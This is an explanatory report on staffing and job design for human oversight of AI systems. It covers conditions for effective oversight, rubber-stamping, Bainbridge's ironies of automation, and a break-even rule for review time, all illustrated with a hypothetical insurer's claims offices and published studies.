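# Staffing and job design for human oversight of AI

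## What human oversight work is and what it requires

Human oversight of AI is assigned work in which a person monitors an AI system or its outputs and can intervene to prevent harm. Hospitals, lenders, public agencies and software companies rely on it as a safeguard, and European law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. Some people do this work full time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) points out that people more typically oversee an AI system alongside their other tasks and over long periods. A lot therefore depends on whether anyone has set aside time for oversight.

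A hypothetical insurer installs the same AI system in its Leeds and Cardiff claims offices to read claims and draft decisions. In Leeds, the manager adds "check the output" to every claims handler's duties and changes nothing else, so the handlers keep the same phone shifts, complaint files and monthly targets. In Cardiff, the manager estimates how long a proper check takes, moves some phone shifts to other staff, and puts the checking hours on the rota. Both offices would tell an auditor that a person checks the AI's decisions, but only Cardiff has set aside time for the work.

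The Leeds arrangement is common enough for the law firm DLA Piper to warn clients that a governance document may keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person limited time. The two offices differ in work design, which is the content and organisation of a person's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes work design in its definition of oversight. Oversight "does not arise incidentally", so an organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. The paper judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a sentence in a job description does not reduce either.

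Anyone with an oversight duty is an overseer. A reviewer is an overseer who checks individual outputs, as the claims handlers do. A manager who watches the system's monthly error rate and can withdraw the system from use is an overseer but not a reviewer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions from that purpose. To be effective, an overseer must meet all four. They must have an action available that would avert a harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be capable of carrying out that action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

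Causal power requires that an overseer's actions can actually influence the system. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or an office that ignores what the overseer reports. Poland's public employment service had a version of this problem between 2014 and 2019, when it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that set how much support they received. Advisors had formal authority to override the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recounts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Lack of time can also take away an overseer's power, even when overrides are allowed. A Leeds handler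 can accept a draft with a click, but if she rejects it she has to decide the claim herself, which she has no time to do, so she has little real power to override.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including knowledge of what to do about it. Of the things oversight requires, a full workload harms this one most directly. A handler can see in a few seconds that a draft decision is fluent and plausible, but checking whether it is right means examining the photographs, the policy wording and the customer's earlier letters. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, sometimes recommended unsafe ones, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes. According to the EDPS, many doctors did not have the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. Seeing the system's answer first also pulls a person's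 judgement towards it. One remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to have people think a case through before they see the output, which takes even longer.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as being able to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, and much of that depends on the job. In their example, a person oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the work is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off, the oversight is ineffective, however conscientious the person is. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US crash investigators noted her distraction, but also that Uber's design did not adequately ensure that she was overseeing the car. Thin staffing makes self-control harder, since an exhausted overseer with no colleague to take over has to keep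 working.

Overseers have fitting intentions when they mean to reduce risk and give the interests of others proper weight. An employer can undermine this condition while leaving the others largely intact, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices and, according to the EDPS, had in theory the power and understanding to override them. But performance targets rewarded the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS also reports experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to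 mitigate bias than from one that was not, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The Leeds handlers, whose targets are based on the number of claims they close, will probably behave similarly.

Most of these cases went wrong in several ways at once, so they do not show how much harm the lack of time caused by itself. The Polish advisors, for example, also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding. Sterz and colleagues also leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. A manager can use their conditions to show that an arrangement fails, but not to work out how many hours would fix it.

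Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk exactly when the person has causal power over it, epistemic access to it and self-control. By this definition, a handler who never had time to read the file was not responsible for the error she approved, but the manager who set her workload may well have been. They caution against applying the definition directly to law, where definitions of responsibility vary, but it makes the common practice of naming a reviewer so that someone is accountable look rather doubtful.

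### Why routine approval may supply no oversight

Suppose the Leeds system pays a claim only after a handler clicks "approve". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this handler constitutive, or a "gate", because the process cannot produce a decision without them. Now suppose the system pays every claim at five o'clock unless somebody stops it. The person watching is corrective, or a "switch", because the process runs without them but they can prevent, change or override what it produces. People usually call the two positions "in the loop" and "on the loop".

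Baum and Laux think that moving from approving a computer's actions to vetoing them changes the kind of role a person has. A well-known scale of automation puts the two one step apart, at level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and level 6 (the computer allows the human a limited time to veto), and shows only a little more machine authority at level 6. Baum and Laux also consider oversight proper to be corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously, and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

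The gate requires only a click, so a handler can approve a payment without reading the draft. Routinely approving AI outputs without forming one's own judgement is called rubber-stamping. When handlers do this, the log shows a human approval beside every payment, but the office has no human oversight, because nobody has monitored the drafts or would have stopped a bad one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the positions differently. It describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping at high throughput. The disagreement with Baum and Laux is smaller than it looks, because they accept that one person can be both gate and overseer. A Cardiff handler who reads the file before she clicks is both. But in their view, being the gate does not by itself make her an overseer. She also needs the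 preparation and the capacity to intervene, and high throughput reduces that capacity.

Holding both roles creates a conflict. The handler knows the work well, but she also has to keep it moving, and she is judging a process that she is part of. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, such as someone who studies patterns across many decisions, or designing the system to show where the reviewer's judgement differs from independent benchmarks. Neither measure removes the conflict, they concede, and adding an overseer means staffing more hours.

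Giving overseers a way to intervene does not guarantee that they have much influence either. In the study by Faas and colleagues, eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read logs of conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week. They were on the loop, since the assistant answered students without their approval, and because they read the logs afterwards, they could affect only its later behaviour. Over the three months, the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The lecturer had wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before exposing students to changes based on it, and the feedback was incorporated into the model only once. Changes to the interface did not resolve the tutors' uncertainty. The study covers one small group on one course, but the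 tutors' difficulty is recognisably a shortage of causal power, and Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for it.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before modern AI existed. She was writing about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. She argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

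Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. The operator's knowledge of the process fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they acquire this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act on minimal information. Operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

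People also struggle with monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

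The irony most relevant to AI is that the organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If the computer works faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept or reject them.

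The vigilance finding applies only partly to an insurance office, because reviewing one claim after another is different from watching a dial. The argument about skill applies better. If the AI system settles the simple claims, the handlers get the disputed and unusual ones, with less everyday practice to draw on. A manager who plans their time from the old average per claim will allow too little. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to current AI and also claims that overseeing wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Some of its evidence is early, including users' own reports and initial findings on brain activity, so this stronger claim is less secure than Bainbridge's.

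### The objection from speed and volume

The main objection to human oversight is that people could not do the job even with better working conditions, because AI systems produce too much, too fast. This objection is strongest for AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little instruction along the way. An agent may write a plan, search files, run programs and change records before anyone looks. Mitchell and colleagues describe users facing many intermediate actions that appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests for permission stop paying attention to what they permit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every action by an agent on a long task "impossible by construction". The difficulty grows with the span of control, which is the number of AI agents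 or systems that an organisation expects one person to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users evaluate the results a search engine returns but have to authorise an agent's actions, which means keeping track of a whole plan as it unfolds. Their objection seems right as a factual claim about reviewing every step.

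Bainbridge considered failures that unfold within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. She wrote that a process that can fail this way needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that nobody should build it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also observed that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them at a rate the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. On this view, human capacity limits what an organisation may deploy and how fast it may run it. The EDPS argues that oversight should complement a sound system, and that treating it as a safety net that justifies a defective one puts an unrealistic burden on the people involved.

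People can still oversee some systems that act too fast for them to intervene. Baum and Laux point out that a driver cannot correct emergency braking as it happens, but a person can set its thresholds beforehand and revise them with experience. They expect this kind of advance control to remain workable for AI agents when reacting to each action is not. A working group at a 2025 seminar sketched a similar division for driverless cars, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The vehicle makes the time-critical decisions and calls a remote overseer in critical situations where a person can still help, for example by choosing another route. The group also noted that one overseer may face simultaneous requests and a fluctuating workload, so even this arrangement needs enough staff to answer the calls.

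The amount of effort can vary with the stakes. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter approaches where it is low. An insurer might reasonably let a well-tested system pay small, undisputed claims on its own, with a spending limit and a later review of a sample. Forbidding this would slow payments and might cause more errors, if the handlers are less accurate than the system. The case for such a deployment depends on the tests, the limit and the sample. Having a handler approve claims without reading them adds nothing to that case and can do harm, because customers and managers will believe that somebody checked.

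## Counting review time when choosing what to automate

When an AI system drafts decisions, people still have to give it the right documents, read its drafts and correct its mistakes. A business case that compares only drafting times leaves out the hours needed for this oversight and so overstates the saving. An organisation should count those hours before it decides what to automate, because some uses of AI save no labour once somebody checks the results properly.

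Glean sells AI search and agents to businesses. Its *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which Glean calls "botsitting". According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, most of that time went on supplying context that the AI lacked (2.3 hours), supervising its output (2.2) and debugging its mistakes (1.7). Workers absorb this work into their day, and it has no budget or owner.

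The survey does not establish a net saving of 4.6 hours, the difference between the two figures. Respondents estimated both figures themselves, and someone who says that AI saves her 11 hours may already have allowed for the time she spends fixing its output. Glean also sells software that supplies AI with context, so it has a commercial interest in finding that missing context wastes time. The survey is decent evidence that the work exists and takes a fair amount of time, but it is not a sound basis for a rota, and an office can get much better figures by measuring its own work.

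### Measuring review work

A manager can start by following a few cases from arrival to closure with the people who handle them, and listing every point where someone supplies missing information, reads an output, corrects it, or rewrites a prompt and reruns it. Most organisations will have to make this list from scratch. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) surveyed 20,000 people who use AI at work. Only 26% of the most advanced users, and 19% of the others, said that their team had documented and repeatable agent workflows, human handoffs and quality standards.

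The list should also include the time of people who receive the output. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that when people pass on AI output without checking it enough, the burden often falls on the recipient, such as a judge, a teacher, a client or a colleague. At an insurer, the complaints team may spend an afternoon on a bad refusal letter that a claims handler approved in ten seconds. A manager who times only the claims handlers will miss that afternoon, which will show up in another team's budget as a rise in complaints.

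The next step is to time the work, and most software already keeps the necessary records. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used the access log of a health record system in San Diego to time 122 physicians, some with AI-drafted replies and some without, as they answered patients' messages. Read time ran from when the physician opened a message to the click that started a reply, and reply time ran from that click to sending. With AI drafts, read time rose by 21.8%, reply time did not change significantly, and the replies became 17.9% longer. The physicians now had to read both the patient's message and the draft, and a study that timed only the writing would have missed this extra work.

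That study dates from 2023, when the models were much weaker, but a later one found the same shift of time from writing to reading. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed 919 replies at a Dutch hospital. Physicians who kept a good part of the AI draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds when they started from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34. The median total was about the same, at 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without.

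Anyone working from logs also has to decide how to handle interruptions. The Dutch researchers discarded messages where the physician took more than ten minutes to begin a reply or more than six minutes to write it, about 4% of messages in each case, because they assumed something else had intervened. That is reasonable for describing a typical reply but riskier for planning staff time, since some of the long intervals may be hard cases that staff still have to handle. A manager should look at a few of them before discarding them.

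AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, save measurable time and have a better record than drafted replies. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians who used a scribe with 478 similar clinicians who did not. The users spent less time on notes and in the record for each appointment. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* found that a physician in an orthopaedic office needed 55 seconds to edit an AI note, compared with 81 seconds to write a note. The saving can look smaller when more of the clinician's work is measured. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that scribes cut documentation during the shift by 72.6 seconds per patient, but cut total time in the record by only 56.6 seconds, while documentation after the shift rose by 9.1 seconds.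 Measuring only documentation during the shift would have overstated the saving by more than a quarter.

Logs leave out the time a reviewer spends walking over to ask a colleague about a policy exclusion, and they include the time a file sits open during lunch. Direct observation can correct for both. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, researchers observed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, 78 with a scribe and 91 without, in matched sessions that let them compare each clinician's work with and without it. Observation is expensive, and people probably check more carefully when somebody is watching, so it works best on a small sample alongside the logs.

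Self-reports are the weakest way to measure time. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The comparison is rough, because the log analysis covered only heavy users and the survey covered everyone. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern with AI-drafted replies, where measured savings were inconsistent although many clinicians felt less burdened. That feeling still matters, since a draft may make a dull task less tiring without making it quicker. Interviews and surveys are also the best way to discover work that no log records. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the scribe company Tandem Health,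 paired the editing records of all the notes in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* with a survey of 177 clinicians.

Even accurate timing does not show whether a reviewer checked the work properly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with two analysts who receive the same AI draft. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive. Lijo therefore pairs the time saved with the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. To measure this change, an auditor checks samples of work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which. Without the audit, a manager who sees review times fall cannot tell whether the drafts have improved or the reviewers have stopped reading them.

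Review times will also vary a lot between people because it is less obvious when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, argues in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) that people generally know when something they are making is finished, but a checker does not know whether an error exists or what it would look like. An office that wants comparable figures has to tell reviewers what a complete check includes before it times them.

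### The break-even rule

With these measurements, a manager can test whether a use of AI saves labour. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the condition as

*r + p × R < H*

where *r* is the time a person spends reviewing each output, *p* is the share of outputs whose errors get past review, *R* is the average rework that each escaped error causes, and *H* is the time the task takes by hand. In words, review plus expected rework must take less time than doing the job manually. How fast the AI produces a draft does not appear in the condition at all. (Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a system can pass this test and still lengthen the queue, which matters when calculating staff numbers.)

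Suppose the Cardiff claims office handles 1,200 claims a week, and a claim takes 30 minutes by hand, so the work takes 600 hours. With the AI system, a handler needs 6 minutes to review a draft decision. The system gets 8% of its drafts wrong, reviewers catch 75% of the errors, and each error that escapes causes 90 minutes of rework. The AI route then takes

6 + 0.08 × 0.25 × 90 = 7.8 minutes per claim,

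or 156 hours a week. Of these, 120 hours are review and 36 are rework on the 24 wrong decisions that get through. The office saves 444 hours, which is an excellent result.

But a manager could easily write a business case that counts all 600 hours as saved because the AI now does the claims. The insurer then cuts or reassigns 600 hours of staff time, leaving no one to do 156 hours of necessary work, which is how an office ends up like Leeds. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, write that good oversight has to be "designed in, budgeted for". For Cardiff, that means recording 444 hours saved in the business case and putting the 120 review hours on the rota. The 36 hours of rework also need a budget, quite possibly in another team. They may arrive weeks after the decisions that caused them, so a short pilot could miss them entirely.

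Review time affects the staffing estimate more than the error rate does. The office would need another 36 hours a week if the system's error rate doubled to 16%, but another 120 if a proper review took 12 minutes instead of 6. Review time is therefore the figure to measure most carefully, and relying on a vendor's demonstration for it is a large risk.

The example makes the simplifying assumption that the 6 minutes include correcting the mistakes reviewers catch. If each of the 72 wrong drafts they catch in a week instead needed a further 30 minutes, because the handler had to decide the claim from the beginning, the total would rise by 36 hours to 192. The assumption is unrealistic at high error rates, since the formula would still give 28.5 minutes and count as a saving even if every draft were wrong. An office with an unreliable system should add a separate term for corrections, as Lijo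 does.

While a person reviews every output, review time also limits how much time a better model can save. The Cardiff office cannot handle claims more than five times as fast as by hand (30 divided by 6), even if the AI never makes a mistake. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 220 professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes by their own estimates. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to assess one and preferred the AI's version to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert then did the task by hand in the remaining cases, the whole process was 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, it was slower than working without AI.

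Current models are much better than GPT-5 was, so the share of rejected drafts would now be lower. But Lijo calculates that if an expert still spent 109 minutes assessing every output, even an instant and perfect model could make the process only 3.7 times as fast. The 109 minutes came from people grading work for a study, and a professional who knows the client might be quicker. Review time would still limit the speedup, and as models improve, review makes up more of the remaining human time.

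The break-even rule counts only labour. In the Cardiff example, if nobody reviewed the drafts, all 96 weekly errors would escape and rework would average 7.2 minutes per claim, which is less than the 7.8 minutes the office spends with review. A manager who cared only about staff hours would therefore abolish review, even though the office would then send out four times as many wrong decisions.

The calculation leaves out the harm that errors do to anyone other than the insurer. A review takes 6 minutes and prevents an escaped error in 6% of claims, so it is worth doing when the total harm from an escaped error is equivalent to more than 100 minutes of work. The insurer's rework accounts for 90 of those minutes, so the harm to others must be equivalent to more than 10. A wrongful refusal that leaves a family's roof open to the rain does far more harm than that, but an overpayment of a few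 pounds may not.

Lijo makes a similar calculation for an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished in 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Those without it took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. The AI was worth using only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that.

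### Sorting a portfolio of AI uses

Most organisations have dozens of possible uses for AI and need to sort them. Some tasks can be automated, which means the AI system does them and people at most oversee the system. Others can be augmented, which means a person still does them with help from AI. Some tasks are better left to people alone.

The manager can start sorting tasks by how serious an error would be and whether it could be undone, because these limit how much the AI may do regardless of how much time it saves. If a mistake would do serious, irreversible harm, a person should do the task unless there is strong evidence that the system is safer. The manager then asks whether a qualified person can check the output without repeating the work, and puts the measured review time into the break-even rule. Workers' preferences can settle the close cases. The table applies these steps to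 invented tasks at the insurer.

| Task | If the AI is wrong | Checking compared with doing | Handlers' view | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying dates and policy numbers from forms | Minor, and easy to correct before payment | Seconds, against the form | Glad to lose it | Automation, with sample checks |
| Drafting decisions on ordinary claims | Wrong payment or refusal, usually reversible | 6 minutes against 30 | Mixed | Automation, with review |
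| Summarising long medical reports | A missing line can change an award | Nearly as long as reading the report | Want help finding passages | Augmentation: AI finds passages, handler reads them |
| Investigating suspected fraud | A false accusation, hard to undo | Repeats much of the investigation | Want to keep it | Augmentation: AI builds a timeline, handler investigates |
| Telling a family that a death claim has failed | Distress that no correction removes | Comes too late | Want to keep it | Human-only |

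The medical summary is the row people are most likely to get wrong, because summarising produces short, readable output and so looks like an ideal job for AI. A reviewer can find out what the summary omits only by reading the report, and by then the summary has saved no time. In an essay for the Taipei Times (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues more generally that AI can speed up work where errors have minor consequences and outputs are easy to test, but that the burden of verification can outweigh the benefit where correctness is hard to observe.

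In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tried to measure how easy it is to check six kinds of document work in regulated finance, using four AI models. If a tool only gave answers, a reviewer had no basis for prioritizing and had to inspect them all. If the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer could start with the least confident answers. The share that needed inspection then fell to 49% on average, and in 17 of 20 setups the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit. Ahuja calculated these results from answer keys and did not time human reviewers, so the 49% is a share of output, not of working hours.

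The results also varied widely by task. When the models summarised real financial filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones. An insurer would have to run the same test on its own documents before letting reviewers skip anything. It should also repeat the runs, because Ahuja found that 57 of 72 combinations of task, model and setup could get one case right in a single demonstration, but only 32 met the stricter standard for regular use.

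*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed source on what workers want. The researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks they performed, 844 in all, and had AI experts rate whether AI agents could do them. After thinking about job loss and whether they enjoyed the work, workers rated how much they wanted an AI system to do each task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

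Combining the two ratings sorts tasks into four zones. AI could do the tasks in both the "green light" and "red light" zones, but workers wanted only the green-light tasks automated. The other two zones divide the tasks AI could not yet do in the same way. The experts gave their ratings in early 2025, so many tasks from those two zones will since have moved into the first two. Workers' preferences may have changed less, though they were milder than the headline figure suggests. A score of 3 meant wanting automation "moderately", and the average reached 4 for only about 7% of tasks.

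Workers' preferences should not override harm to customers. A handler may want to stop handling injury claims, but that does not make it safe to automate them. Preferences are useful because people who do a task know things about it that a process map leaves out, and because the remaining tasks will make up somebody's job. In Glean's survey, 51% of workers said AI had automated work they would have preferred to keep. If an insurer automates everything its handlers like and leaves them to check drafts all day, good handlers may leave. Tate and Yang warn that more junior colleagues may then replace the experts and approve AI output faster because they trust it more.

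### Augmentation or replacement

Some people think organisations should favour augmentation on principle. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, one of Shao's co-authors, made the best-known case for this in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He argued that AI built to imitate people tends to replace them, which weakens workers' bargaining power and concentrates wealth and power among those who control the technology. AI that extends what people can do keeps them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. It can also create more value, because it makes new things possible instead of doing existing work more cheaply. The trap in the title is that companies, engineers and governments all have incentives to prefer AI that replaces people.

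The opposing argument is that people should not be involved in decisions they don't improve. If an AI system decides better than the claims handler, involving her costs money and may make the decisions worse, and a customer whose claim is wrongly refused gets little comfort from knowing that a human took part. This argument extends Bainbridge's point about the irony of having a person check a computer that outperforms them.

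Many experiments have tested whether people add something to an AI's work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. So an experiment that compares assisted people only with unassisted people will usually favour augmentation, even where the AI would have done better alone.

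The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone, which is more useful for a manager to know than the average. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that people who are worse than the AI are bad at both.

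These experiments used older systems, mostly not generative AI, but the finding has held up. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself.

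Other recent work points the other way. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and attributes the benefit to active questioning and error-checking rather than passive acceptance of the AI's answers. GPT-4o is far behind current models, though, and the meta-analyses suggest that the human contribution shrinks or turns negative as the AI's lead over the person grows. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies overlooked design features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better combined results, although the difference was tentative. Workplaces may have the same problem, since a handler who never hears which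 of her approvals led to complaints has no way to learn when the AI is wrong.

An organisation can run the same comparison on its own work by taking a sample of past cases with known correct outcomes and having handlers decide some alone, the AI decide some alone, and handlers with AI drafts decide the rest. In the Cardiff example, the AI alone gets 8% of claims wrong and review reduces this to 2%, assuming reviewers never change a correct draft to a wrong one. An office that counts only the errors reviewers catch will miss the ones they introduce. If the Cardiff reviewers wrongly changed about one in fifteen of the 1,104 correct drafts each week, they would introduce as many errors as they removed, and the insurer would have spent 120 hours on review without reducing its error rate.

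The experiments are a weaker guide to oversight than to routine decisions. In over 95% of the setups that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results are therefore evidence against having a weaker decision-maker rule on every case. They provide little evidence about someone who audits samples, watches for a change in the error rate or can shut the system down, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether that person would prevent a rare disaster. If handlers add nothing to ordinary claims, it makes sense to move some of their review hours to this kind of oversight and to the disputed claims where they do better than the AI.

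Brynjolfsson's argument is mainly about power and income, which the experiments did not measure, so they do not refute it. An employer might reasonably keep people in a task to preserve their skills or livelihoods. But describing that decision to customers as a safeguard would be misleading when a test has shown that it makes outcomes worse. Shao and colleagues found that workers wanted automation for nearly half of their tasks, but that in 45.2% of occupations they most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI. These preferences do not support a blanket rule for or against automation.

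The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a replacement that went wrong. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, and by December it was presenting its hiring freeze as a success (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting human agents again.

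The reversal was smaller than it sounds. Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and the new agents were freelancers, meant partly to replace its thousands of outsourced workers. Customer Experience Dive reported at the time that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, by early 2026 the company said the AI did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, and it was presenting human support as a premium service. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) describes the arrangement in June 2026 as a hybrid of AI and human agents.

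Klarna seems to have first treated customer service as one task and later sorted its inquiries, sending simple ones to the AI and some others to people. Its published figures cover volume, speed and repeat contacts, but not how often the AI or the agents gave a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether people were better at the inquiries they got back. Klarna discovered the loss of quality only after it had let staff numbers fall. Auditing finished conversations beforehand might have revealed the problem more cheaply.

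## Choosing which outputs a person reviews, when and how closely

The Cardiff claims office spends 120 hours a week on review because it gives each of its 1,200 claims the same 6 minutes. Reviewers could instead read only the drafts that the AI system flags, a random sample, or claims the office has already paid. Two reviewers could also check the same claim separately. Each arrangement catches different errors, and an office with varied work will probably need more than one.

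The table compares them using the Cardiff figures. The system gets 96 drafts a week wrong, and a reviewer who spends 6 minutes on a wrong draft has a 75% chance of catching the error. For escalation, suppose the system flags 200 claims, including 60 of the 96 wrong drafts. The hours cover review but not rework.

| Workflow | Review hours a week | Wrong decisions that take effect | What it misses | Where it suits |
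|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every draft | 120 | 24 | Errors that a reviewer cannot see in the file | Serious or irreversible actions, at a volume people can read |
| Escalation of flagged drafts | 20 | 51 | Errors in drafts that nothing flags | Errors that cluster in recognisable cases |
| Random sample of 10%, before payment | 12 | 89 | Most errors, and rare ones almost entirely | Measuring a system whose errors are reversible |
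| Review of every claim after payment | 120 | 96, of which reviewers later find 72 | The chance to prevent harm | Reversible actions that cannot wait |
| Two independent reviewers | 240 | 6 at best | Errors that both overlook | Serious errors that are hard to see |

### Approval and escalation

When a person must approve every output, a reviewer reads the file and the AI system's draft, then approves, changes or rejects the draft before the claimant hears anything. Every decision is checked before it affects the claimant, but correct drafts wait in the same queue as wrong ones, and most of the reading finds no errors. Cardiff's reviewers read about 17 drafts for each error they catch. If the system's error rate fell to 0.8%, they would read about 167 for each error caught, and reviewing would still take 120 hours. Requiring approval for every output therefore makes most sense when errors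 are common, or when even a rare error would do serious, irreversible harm.

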